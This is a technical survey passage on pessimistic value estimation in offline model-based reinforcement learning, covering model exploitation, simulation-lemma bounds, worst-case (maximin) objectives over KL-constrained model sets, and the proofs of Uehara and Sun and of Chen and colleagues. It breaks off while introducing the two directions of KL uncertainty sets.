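# Pessimistic value estimation over KL-constrained sets of learned models in reinforcement learning

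## How a policy comes to exploit errors in a learned model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. A model-based agent first learns a model of its environment, which predicts what each action leads to, and then works out how to behave by trying actions in the model rather than in the real environment. This greatly reduces the amount of real experience the agent needs, and it may be the only option where real experience is slow or dangerous. But every learned model has errors, and a search for the highest-scoring behaviour tends to find behaviour whose score those errors raise. Researchers call it model exploitation when behaviour scores well in the learned model because of the model's errors but badly in the real environment.

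Pessimistic value estimation is a family of defences against this exploitation. One version uses Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent considers an uncertainty set containing every model within a fixed divergence, the radius ε, of the best-fitting one. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any model in the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

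### States, policies and fitted models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward R(s, a), a distribution d₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition model P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and not on anything earlier. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the policy's value is the expected discounted sum of them, also called its expected return:

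J_P(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, so the discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the bounds below, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). The subscript P denotes the transition model, since the same policy generally has a different value under a different model.

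The agent does not know P. It has a dataset D of recorded transitions (s, a, s′), and the standard way to turn these into a model is maximum likelihood: among all settings θ of the model's parameters, take the one that gives the recorded outcomes the highest average log-probability,

θ̂ = argmax_θ E_D[ log P_θ(s′ | s, a) ].

With few enough states, the maximum-likelihood model P̂ can be fitted by counting. If an action led to a given next state in 7 of 10 recorded tries, the fitted probability is 0.7. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must fit P̂ and choose a policy using only the dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The quality of the chosen policy therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit.

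Two measures of distance between distributions recur throughout the theory. The KL divergence of q from p is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of how much more log-probability p gives them than q does. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and it depends on their order. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.51 nats and KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.37. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the θ that brings the model closest, in average KL divergence, to the observed frequencies.

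Total variation distance is easier to picture. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation between the two coins is 0.4. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), converts any limit on KL divergence into a limit on total variation. A KL limit of 0.37 nats allows a total variation of at most 0.43, which is close to the coins' 0.4. The inequality is useful because most results on value errors use total variation, while the uncertainty sets use KL.

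### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose an agent has ten actions, each worth exactly 5, and estimates each value with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the estimate for the chosen action averages about 6.5, although its true value is 5.

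Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and showed that the disappointment comes from the act of selection, even when every estimate is right on average. The general reason is Jensen's inequality. If Ĵ(π) is an unbiased estimate of each policy's value, then

E[ max_π Ĵ(π) ] ≥ max_π E[ Ĵ(π) ] = max_π J_P(π),

and the inequality is strict whenever noise can change which policy comes out on top. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same optimistic bias for data-driven optimisation in general. Values computed in a fitted model are not even unbiased, as a rule, because value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. Selection adds its own error on top of that.

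The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Two equal actions give an overestimate of 0.56, ten give 1.54, and thirty-nine give 2.15. The number of policies grows much faster, and two actions and twenty states give about a million deterministic ones. Their estimated values are correlated, so they can't be treated as a million independent draws. A better count is the number of policies that could be optimal under some transition model. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on planning loss in 2015 that depends on this number. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues estimated it in randomly generated environments in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and found that it rises gradually with the discount factor, so an agent that plans less far ahead chooses among fewer policies.

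In the ten-action example, the agent overestimates the value of its choice but loses no reward, because every action is worth the same. It loses reward when the actions differ both in value and in how precisely the data determine that value. Suppose nine actions are worth 5 and the agent knows it, while a tenth, which the dataset hardly contains, is worth 3, and its estimate has a standard error of 3. The tenth action will look best about a quarter of the time. When it does, its estimated value averages about 6.8, but its true value is still 3. Selection favours the option about which the agent has the least information, and more data on the other nine would not help. A model can therefore be highly accurate on its training data and still mislead an optimiser badly. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about policy learning in general.

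In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reported an early case. They trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned copy of a video game, and in some runs it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. With the model's randomness turned nearly off, the agent survived 2,086 time steps in the model but 193 in the real game, where random play lasts 210. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) treated model exploitation as a recognised problem, but found that policies trained on short imagined runs starting from real states did not exploit the model.

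### How errors grow over many steps

The length of those imagined runs matters because a small error at one step puts the agent in a slightly wrong place for the next. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this into a bound. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between P(· | s, a) and P̂(· | s, a) over all states and actions, and suppose for simplicity that the agent knows the rewards. Then for every policy

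|J_P(π) − J_P̂(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because the model can err at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the other because each error can affect the rewards at all later steps. An error of up to ρ in a learned reward adds only ρ/(1 − γ), since it does not change which states the agent reaches.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the classical proof counts too much. It lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step for ever, which soon comes to more than all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap between the real and the modelled distribution over states instead. At the start the overlap is complete, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, and so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. Adding up the consequences gives

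|J_P(π) − J_P̂(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

and no smaller bound holds in general. A two-state environment attains it: in reality the agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step, while in the model it slips with probability δ into a state that pays nothing.

With a per-step error of 1% and γ = 0.9, the tight bound on the error in value is 0.83 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50 out of a possible 100, while the classical bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. Even with a 1% error per step, the value estimate can therefore be off by about half the maximum value when γ = 0.99.

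These bounds are upper limits, and the actual error can be much smaller. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended a version of the lemma for smooth, deterministic environments to cover learned rewards and checked it in 525 configurations. The bound held in all of them and was about 65 times the actual error at the median, though in the closest cases the error came within 0.1% of the bound. Model errors also do less harm in practice when horizons are short. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans after every real step. When the agent had to swing up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual returns stayed close. This is only one task, and the model happened to be accurate on it, but the result agrees with what Janner and colleagues saw.

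For an agent that optimises in the model, the relevant quantity is the loss from following π̂, the best policy in P̂, in place of π\*, the best in reality. Lobel and Parr split it as follows:

J_P(π\*) − J_P(π̂) ≤ [ J_P(π\*) − J_P̂(π\*) ] + [ J_P̂(π̂) − J_P(π̂) ].

Each bracket is the model's error in evaluating one policy, so the loss is at most twice the simulation-lemma bound. The policy in the first bracket depends only on the environment, not on the model's errors. But the optimiser selected the policy in the second bracket for its high score in the model, so that bracket contains all the selection bias described in the ten-action example.

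### Why a fixed dataset cannot correct the errors

The simulation lemma needs δ to be small at every state and action. Fitting to data controls the error only where there are data. Janner and colleagues made the difference explicit with two quantities: m, the model's average error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and d, the largest total variation distance between that policy's action choices and the new policy's. The new policy's real value can then fall below its value in the model by as much as

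2γ(m + 2d)/(1 − γ)² + 4d/(1 − γ).

If the model has no error on the data (m = 0) and the new policy differs by only d = 0.01, the formula gives 400 at γ = 0.99, four times the largest possible value. Janner and colleagues themselves called this sort of analysis overly pessimistic. They measured a model's error as the policy moved away from the data and found that it did grow, but more slowly for models with more training data. This is reassuring for policies near the data, but offers little reassurance about the distant policies that an optimiser is free to pick.

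An agent with access to the environment can test its estimates. If the tenth action seems to be worth 6.8, the agent tries it, receives 3, and refits. An offline agent cannot do this. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) locates offline exploitation in regions where the data is sparse, and gives the example of a maze-solving agent that reaches its goal early because its model lets it pass through a wall. If no trajectory in the dataset runs into that wall, nothing in the data contradicts the shortcut.

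Keeping exploitation in check can take a lot of real interaction. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a battle game between two teams of five heroes, and used real games only to test the policy and retrain the model. In early runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. It was learning to stop fighting because the model gave too much reward for safe play. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. Their strongest correlation with real wins had an absolute value of 0.37, compared with 0.84 for kills in real games.

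On its original training games, the model predicted the right rate of tower falls, a main step towards winning, but on games played by the trained policy it predicted 1.79 times the true number. Retraining it on such games brought its prediction to within 16% of the true number and raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points. Retraining did not stop the collapses, which ended only after Kieto removed the penalty for dying and added a KL penalty that kept the policy close to its best version so far, as judged by real games. The whole procedure used about 46,000 real games, whereas an offline learner cannot play new games to detect or correct its model's errors.

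Checking the model on held-out data instead tests it on the data's distribution, not the policy's. This check can even rank models in the wrong order for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one learned model on a navigation task. The version with the worst one-step predictions was by a wide margin the best for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so comparing the three cannot establish why that version was better for planning.

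### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Everything so far concerns how large the errors in value are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from May 2026, asks instead whether the model puts policies in the right order. It calls two transition models P and P̂ exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_P(π) > J_P(π′) and J_P̂(π′) > J_P̂(π).

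The model assigns π′ a higher value than π, although π is better in reality. Overestimation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this reversal. A model that doubled every policy's value would preserve their order. The ten equal actions produce an overestimate of 1.5 but no reversal, because their true values are the same. The poorly known action worth 3 produces both an overestimate and a reversal.

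The main theorem is that, in a finite environment, any pair of models is exploitable on every policy set that contains an open subset, unless the two models rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. An open subset is roughly a set in which one can vary all the action probabilities a little in every direction.

A learned model P̂ either ranks all policies correctly or reverses some pair. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and therefore a smooth function of them. If, at some policy in the open subset, the direction in which value rises fastest under P differs from the direction under P̂, then some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open subset, they agree for all policies because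 the values are ratios of polynomials, and the two models then rank all policies alike.

The reversals also occur among good policies, because the theorem covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies. However, it does not establish how large the reversals are. Choosing the worse of two policies that are both within 0.1 of the true optimum loses at most 0.1, and a far smaller reversal would satisfy the theorem.

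The definition copies one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for reward hacking, in which the environment stays fixed and an imperfect reward function reverses the order of two policies. The gradient argument covers both cases and recovers their impossibility result. Every case of model exploitation also yields a case of reward hacking, which can be constructed by keeping the true transitions and building a second reward from the difference between how often the two policies visit each state and action. The converse is false. If one reward function rewards only the first action and another rewards only the second, whatever the state, the two conflict, but no error about transitions could matter.

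When the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that there is a different, informative reward function that does not reverse the ranking of any two policies. The same conditions are not enough for transition models. In the paper's counterexample, every possible transition model ranks the task's three policies in the same order, so no model with a different ranking exists. This shows only that the guarantee does not carry over, not that short lists are dangerous. A full characterisation for finite lists is an open problem.

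### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also has a relaxed definition. Call the pair exploitable at tolerance τ (the paper's letter is ε) if π beats π′ by more than τ in reality while π′ beats π by more than τ in the model. A disagreement that large needs a value error of more than τ on at least one of the two policies. If the tight simulation lemma rules out errors above τ, it rules out such reversals too. Solving for the horizon gives

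H(τ, δ) = ½ [ 1 + τ + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ ) ],

and whenever the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no reversal beyond τ exists on any policy set. A rougher rule is that the horizon should stay below √(τ/δ). With a per-step error of 1% and a tolerance of 1, the exact formula allows a horizon of 11 steps and the rough one 10. To plan 100 steps ahead at the same tolerance, the model's error would have to be about one part in ten thousand.

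In offline learning, δ can be large because it is a maximum over all states and actions. A single action missing from the dataset can leave δ as high as 1, in which case H falls to 1 + τ, barely more than one step.

The formula also doesn't distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. A model's distance from the true one limits the damage, but within that limit the damage depends on the direction of the error. The paper gives small examples at γ = 0.9, where values run up to 10, for a family of policies with a single adjustable probability. One model, at a total variation distance of 0.81 from the true one, reversed the order of policies by at most 0.66 in value, while a closer model, at 0.64, produced a reversal of 4.35. A third, which blended the true transitions with uniform randomness, was 0.14 away and preserved the whole order.

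No defence that works from a fixed dataset can guarantee a correct ranking of all policies if the data are compatible with two transition models that rank policies differently. By the theorem, the two models put some pair of policies in opposite orders. The defence computes one ranking from the data, whether it takes a worst case over models or subtracts a penalty from the reward, and that ranking is the same whichever model is true. It therefore reverses or ties the pair under at least one of the models.

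The agent can still limit the damage by replacing the model's score with one that never exceeds a policy's real value. The second bracket of the two-bracket inequality, which contains the harm from selection, is then at most zero. The agent's loss is then limited to how far the new score undervalues the best policy, which depends on how well the data cover that policy. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out, an agent that avoids whatever its data cover thinly gives up some ability to generalise, and it will miss good policies that lie there.

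## What is proved about maximising the worst-case value

The lowest value over a set of models is a score that never exceeds a policy's real value, provided the true model is in the set. Let P be the true transition model, as before, and let U be the uncertainty set, with members P′. A policy's worst-case value is

J_U(π) = min_{P′ ∈ U} J_P′(π),

and the agent picks the policy for which it is highest:

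π_U = argmax_π min_{P′ ∈ U} J_P′(π).

Researchers call this the maximin objective. The worst-case model can differ between policies, so the agent is not simply planning in one pessimistic model.

### From a lower bound to a guarantee

If U contains P, then J_U(π) ≤ J_P(π) for every policy π at once, because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member. The inequality therefore holds for the policy the search selects. Unbiased estimates lack this property, which is why they suffer from the optimizer's curse.

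Now take any other policy π_c as a comparator. The agent's shortfall against it splits into three parts:

J_P(π_c) − J_P(π_U) = [ J_P(π_c) − J_U(π_c) ] + [ J_U(π_c) − J_U(π_U) ] + [ J_U(π_U) − J_P(π_U) ].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π_U has the highest worst-case value. The last is at most zero because of the lower bound. Therefore

J_P(π_c) − J_P(π_U) ≤ J_P(π_c) − J_U(π_c).

The real value of the agent's policy π_U falls short of a comparator's by at most the gap between the comparator's real and worst-case values. The real value of π_U also has an absolute lower bound, its worst-case value J_U(π_U), which depends only on U and the policy.

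The argument so far doesn't use statistics or KL divergence, which are needed to show that U contains P and that the comparator's gap is small. These two aims conflict because a larger set is more likely to contain P, but its worst-case values are the same or lower, which can widen the gap.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent must choose once between action A, estimated at 5 ± 0.2, and action B, estimated at 6 ± 3, and the true values lie in those ranges. The worst-case values are 4.8 for A and 3 for B, so a pessimistic agent picks A, while an agent that compares only the point estimates picks B.

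Suppose A is truly worth 5. Pessimism, which chooses A, gains 1 if B is worth 4 and loses 2 if B is worth 7. This loss is consistent with the guarantee, which in the second case bounds the shortfall relative to B by 7 − 3 = 4. The bound relative to A is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2.

The pessimistic (maximin) rule picks A, which secures the highest value that the agent can be sure of, 4.8. Even in this example, B is better on two other criteria. B has the higher average value if all its values between 3 and 9 are equally likely, and picking B has the smaller maximum regret. Picking B falls short of the better option by at most 2.2 (when A is worth 5.2 and B is worth 3), while picking A can fall short by 4.2 (when A is worth 4.8 and B is worth 9). The case for maximin is stronger when there are thousands of options like B, because selection bias is then larger.

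### Uehara and Sun's theorems

Uehara and Sun (2021) used the comparator argument to prove a guarantee for finite datasets in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. Their algorithm, Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), starts from a model class 𝓜, a set of candidate transition models that they assume contains P. The agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The n recorded state-action pairs are independent draws from a distribution ρ, and each next state is drawn from P.

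The two versions of CPPO build U differently. The total-variation version fits the maximum-likelihood model P̂ and keeps every candidate whose squared total variation distance from P̂, averaged over the recorded pairs, is at most a threshold ξ. The likelihood-ratio version keeps every candidate whose average log-probability on the recorded outcomes is within ζ of the highest average among the candidates. Both thresholds are of order ln(|𝓜|/α)/n, where |𝓜| is the number of candidates and α is the probability that the guarantee fails. The likelihood-ratio version is generally easier to compute because it uses only the probabilities of the recorded outcomes.

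To measure coverage, let d_c be the distribution of state-action pairs that the comparator visits in the real environment. The coverage coefficient is

C(π_c) = max_{P′ ∈ 𝓜} E_{(s,a)∼d_c}[ TV(P′, P)² ] / E_{(s,a)∼ρ}[ TV(P′, P)² ],

where TV(P′, P) is the distance between the two models' next-state distributions at (s, a). The coefficient is large if some candidate is nearly right on the data but badly wrong where the comparator goes. It never exceeds the largest ratio d_c(s, a)/ρ(s, a). If the comparator spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data, for instance, that ratio is at least 20. The coefficient can be much smaller when the candidates share structure. If each candidate assumes one friction coefficient for the whole floor, data from one corner are informative about the rest, and C(π_c) can be finite even if the comparator visits places that the data never reach.

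Theorem 1 concerns the total-variation version. With probability at least 1 − α, for every comparator simultaneously,

J_P(π_c) − J_P(π_U) ≤ c/(1 − γ)² · √( C(π_c) · ln(c′|𝓜|/α) / n ),

where c and c′ are unspecified constants. Theorem 2 gives the same bound for the likelihood-ratio version. The bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. The number of candidate models matters only through its logarithm, and the number of policies does not appear at all, because the lower bound covers all policies at once. The comparator may even be a policy that acts on its entire history. Uehara and Sun contrast this with a pessimistic method that learns values directly. When they adapt it to the same model class, its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

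The proof of Theorem 1 has three steps. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that P̂ is close to P on average under ρ. A concentration inequality carries this over to the recorded pairs, so P passes the threshold and belongs to U. Next, any other model in U is close to P̂ and therefore close to P, first on the recorded pairs and then, by concentration again, under ρ. The last step uses an averaged form of the simulation lemma,

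J_P(π_c) − J_P′(π_c) ≤ E_{(s,a)∼d_c}[ TV(P′, P) ] / (1 − γ)².

This form uses the average error over the state-action pairs the comparator visits, rather than the largest error at any state and action. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance. The coverage coefficient then bounds the average squared distance over d_c in terms of the average over ρ, which the second step has already bounded.

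Theorem 3 extends the likelihood-ratio result to infinite classes. It replaces |𝓜| with a bracketing number, which counts how many pairs of lower and upper functions it takes to sandwich every candidate closely. For a finite environment with |S| states and |A| actions and no restriction on the candidates, a corollary gives

J_P(π_c) − J_P(π_U) ≤ c/(1 − γ)² · √( C_∞(π_c) · |S|²|A| · ln(c′n|S||A|/α) / n ),

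where C_∞(π_c) is the largest ratio d_c/ρ. Both versions of CPPO satisfy it, with thresholds adjusted to the larger class.

With 20 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, α = 5%, perfect coverage (C_∞ = 1) and the unspecified constants set to 1, the bound falls below 10, the largest possible value, only after about 1.7 million transitions, or roughly 42,000 for each state-action pair. An agent would surely do well with far less data. The theorem is useful for understanding how the error scales and what the data must cover, but not for predicting how large the error will be.

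### Why the data need to cover only the comparator

If an agent plans in P̂ alone, its loss also depends on the model's error in evaluating the policy it chooses, so a guarantee of this kind needs data that cover every policy the agent might choose. Uehara and Sun note that earlier guarantees that assumed only a correct model class required such global coverage.

The maximin agent needs a value for its chosen policy that is not too high, even if it is inaccurate. If the policy reaches states and actions that are rare in the data, the models in U can disagree widely about what happens next, and J_U takes the lowest of the resulting values. This may be a severe underestimate, but it does not exceed the policy's true value if U contains the true model. If the agent still chooses such a policy, its worst-case value is at least as high as the comparator's.

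The policy that collected the data is always a covered comparator. If ρ is that policy's distribution of visits, its coefficient is 1, so the agent does at least about as well as that policy once n is large. Further improvement depends on whether the data cover a better policy. If the optimal policy relies on an action that never occurs in the dataset, and the model class does not link that action to recorded ones, the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no bound against it.

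Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective so that the agent can start from any reference policy π_ref, whether or not the data cover it. Their method, ARMOR, takes the worst case of the difference from the reference:

max_π min_{P′ ∈ U} [ J_P′(π) − J_P′(π_ref) ].

The reference policy scores zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero. If U contains the true model P, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference in reality. In the two-action example, an agent with B as its reference would keep B, because A might be worse by 4.2, whereas plain maximin would switch to A.

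### The theorem for KL sets

Chen, Venugopal and Schneider (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for a set defined by KL divergence:

U = { P′ ∈ 𝓜 : E_{(s,a)∼D}[ KL( P̂(· | s, a) ‖ P′(· | s, a) ) ] ≤ ε }.

The average runs over the recorded state-action pairs. Each model here gives a joint distribution over the reward and the next state, so the agent learns the rewards too. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that U contains P with probability at least 1 − α/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

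J_P(π_c) − J_P(π_U) ≤ √C(π_c)/(1 − γ)² · √( 4ε + c( √(ℓ/n) + ℓ/n ) ),

where ℓ = ln(2|U|/α) and |U| is the number of models in the set. The coverage coefficient is the one above, with the distances now between joint distributions of reward and next state and with ρ as the distribution that the data-collecting policy visits.

The proof starts from the same comparator inequality, then applies the averaged simulation lemma and the coverage coefficient. It must then show that every P′ in U is close to P. Squared total variation is at most the KL divergence, so on the recorded pairs P and P′ are each within ε of P̂ in average squared distance. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², P and P′ are within 4ε of each other. Pinsker's inequality would improve this to 2ε. Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is from its expectation. Applying it extends the bound from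 the recorded pairs to ρ and adds the terms in ℓ/n.

This last step has a small gap. It applies Bernstein's inequality to all models in U together, but U depends on the data. Strictly, the step should apply the inequality to the whole class 𝓜, which would replace |U| with |𝓜| in ℓ. The version for finite environments in the paper's appendix avoids this by covering all of 𝓜 with a finite grid.

### Where the slower rate comes from

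The radii that Chen and colleagues derive for finite and Gaussian models shrink roughly as 1/n, so the 4ε term contributes an error of order n^(−1/2). But √(ℓ/n) is itself inside a square root, so it contributes an error of order n^(−1/4). Halving this larger error takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four times as much.

The difference between an n^(−1/2) bound and an n^(−1/4) bound is large at long horizons. Suppose C(π_c) and the constants are all 1 and the logarithm is 17, roughly its value for a million candidates at α = 5%. At γ = 0.9, the n^(−1/2) bound drops below the largest possible value after 1,700 transitions and the n^(−1/4) bound after 170,000. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 170,000 and 1.7 billion.

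KL divergence is not responsible for this. Bernstein's inequality involves the variance of the squared distance TV(P′, P)², and Chen and colleagues bound that variance by 1. Uehara and Sun use a sharper fact in their total-variation proof: because the squared distance lies between 0 and 1, its variance is no larger than its mean. Let x be the mean under ρ and y the average over the recorded pairs. Bernstein's inequality then gives

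x ≤ y + √(2xℓ/n) + ℓ/(3n).

The square root is at most x/2 + ℓ/n, so x ≤ 2y + 3ℓ/n. In the KL proof, y is at most 4ε, so when ℓ includes |𝓜|, the expression under the outer root becomes 8ε + 3ℓ/n. If the radius is of order 1/n, the guarantee for KL sets recovers the n^(−1/2) rate.

### The dispute over the likelihood-ratio proof

In a footnote, Chen and colleagues state that the analysis of the likelihood-ratio version of CPPO is incorrect. They name Lemmas 6 and 7 in its appendix but do not say what the error is. Theorems 2 and 3 depend on these lemmas. The proof of Theorem 1 uses neither, so the objection would not affect it.

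Lemma 7 limits how much better than P any candidate can fit the data. For a fixed candidate P′ and a next state drawn from P, the ratio P′(s′ | s, a)/P(s′ | s, a) has expectation at most 1, because multiplying by P and summing over next states leaves only the probabilities under P′. The product of these ratios over all n transitions also has expectation at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds |𝓜|/α with probability at most α/|𝓜|. Summing these probabilities over the candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, no candidate's total log-probability exceeds P's by more than ln(|𝓜|/α). A threshold ζ of ln(|𝓜|/α)/n therefore keeps P in the set with at least that probability. With a million candidates and α = 5%, the limit on the total difference is 16.8 nats, regardless of the size of the dataset.

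Lemma 6 is the other half, that candidates far from P fit noticeably worse. The proof takes the square root of the same ratio. Its expectation is Σ √(P·P′), which falls further below 1 the more the two distributions differ, so the product over many transitions becomes very small. The same use of Markov's inequality gives, for all candidates in a finite class,

E_ρ[ TV(P′, P)² ] ≤ E_D[ ln(P/P′) ] + 2 ln(|𝓜|/α)/n.

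For any candidate in the set, the first term on the right is at most ζ, so both lemmas hold for finite classes, and Theorem 2 follows.

For infinite classes, Uehara and Sun replace each candidate with a slightly larger function from a finite list. Each of these functions can sum to 1 + 1/n instead of 1, which multiplies the expected product by at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ ≤ e. In the printed proofs, one equation uses the true model where it should use the candidate that the list approximates, another has ε in place of the number e, and the failure probability comes out as e times the stated one. Correcting the symbols and adjusting the constants fixes these errors without changing the rate. The argument requires a state space of finite volume, so it does not cover Gaussian models over unbounded states. The footnote's complaint is justified for the printed details, but the theorems still hold.

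Related work supports this reading. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) uses the same kind of likelihood set for agents that explore, and relies on the set containing the true model with high probability. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) proves the corresponding lemma by a likelihood-ratio argument and calls it standard. If the environment is finite and the candidates are unrestricted, the disputed set is identical to the KL set, because the fitted probabilities are the recorded frequencies, so averaging a log-ratio over recorded outcomes is the same as taking its expectation under P̂.

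Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, proved a sharper guarantee for the likelihood-ratio version. Sun is one of the authors, so this is not an outside check. They consider K trajectories of fixed length, each with a total reward between 0 and 1, and a finite model class. With ℓ now equal to ln(|𝓜|/α), the shortfall is at most

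c( √( C · Var(π_c) · ℓ / K ) + C · ℓ / K ),

where Var(π_c) is the variance of the comparator's total reward and C is a coverage coefficient of their own. The length of the trajectories does not appear, whereas the bound in Theorem 2 grows with the square of the effective horizon. A comparator whose total reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a first term ten times smaller than one with 0.5. If the environment's transitions are deterministic, only the 1/K term remains.

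### How the guarantees depend on their assumptions

The theorems of Uehara and Sun and of Chen and colleagues assume that the recorded state-action pairs are independent. Real datasets usually consist of trajectories, in which each state depends on the one before, and a thousand trajectories of a thousand steps can contain much less information than a million independent draws. The likelihood-ratio argument for keeping P in the set still holds for trajectories, because it needs only that each next state be drawn from P given everything earlier. The proofs need independence to relate averages over the recorded pairs to averages under ρ.

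Wang and colleagues avoid that step by measuring coverage on the recorded pairs themselves. Their data-collector may choose each action based on all earlier data. The difficulty then becomes bounding the coverage coefficient, which they do by assumption. They also show that the coefficient is at most 2/p if a fixed policy collects at least 2 ln(|S||A|H)/p² trajectories of length H and visits every state-action pair with probability at least p at each step. For 40 pairs, 100 steps and p = 1%, this requires about 166,000 trajectories and gives a coefficient of at most 200.

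The assumption that the model class contains P is harder to drop. If the class does not contain P, more data will not put P into U. U shrinks around the best-fitting candidates instead, and the lower bound can fail. The error is limited if U contains a model P° whose total variation distance from P is at most δ at every state and action. Then J_U(π) ≤ J_P°(π), and by the simulation lemma J_P°(π) exceeds J_P(π) by a limited amount, so selection bias returns on a smaller scale and adds that amount to the shortfall. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1% per step can add up to 9 out of a possible 100.

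A richer class is more likely to contain P, but it has a larger |𝓜| or bracketing number. Chen and colleagues rely on deep networks to represent the environment adequately and leave bounding the size of such a class to future work. The theorem therefore provides no numerical value of ℓ for the networks used in practice.

Finally, the proofs assume that the agent solves the maximin problem exactly. Suppose that the search for the worst model stops at one whose value is up to η above the true minimum, and that the search for the best policy stops within κ of the highest score. Repeating the three-bracket argument gives

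J_P(π_c) − J_P(π̃) ≤ [ J_P(π_c) − J_U(π_c) ] + η + κ

for the policy π̃ that the agent ends up with. Of the two errors, η is the more worrying. An incomplete search for the worst model makes the score too high, and the policy search is drawn to exactly those policies whose bad models the agent has failed to find.

Uehara and Sun point to algorithms from robust planning that are practical when there are few enough states to list. Those algorithms typically choose the worst case separately for each state and action, whereas the sets here impose one limit across the whole dataset. For larger problems, Uehara and Sun suggest approximations but leave the formal justification open. Chen and colleagues note that their guarantee also requires solving the maximin problem well. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that RAMBO, which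 approximates the worst case by training the model with gradient steps to lower the policy's value, can severely underestimate values and suffer exploding gradients.

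## Which models a KL constraint admits and which is worst

Finding the worst model is hard in general, but for a single state-action pair it takes little more than a search over one number. For such a pair, let Q be the fitted model's distribution over next states, and let P now be any candidate distribution, not just the true one. Let v(x) be the value of arriving in next state x. The worst model is the P that minimizes the expected value E_P[v] subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence between P and Q. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so the limit can apply to either KL(P‖Q) or KL(Q‖P), and the two choices admit different models.

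### Two directions, two sets

Nilim and El Ghaoui named both versions in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The relative entropy set contains every P with KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε, and the likelihood set contains every P with KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ε. The sets differ most in the probability they allow for outcomes that never occurred in the data.

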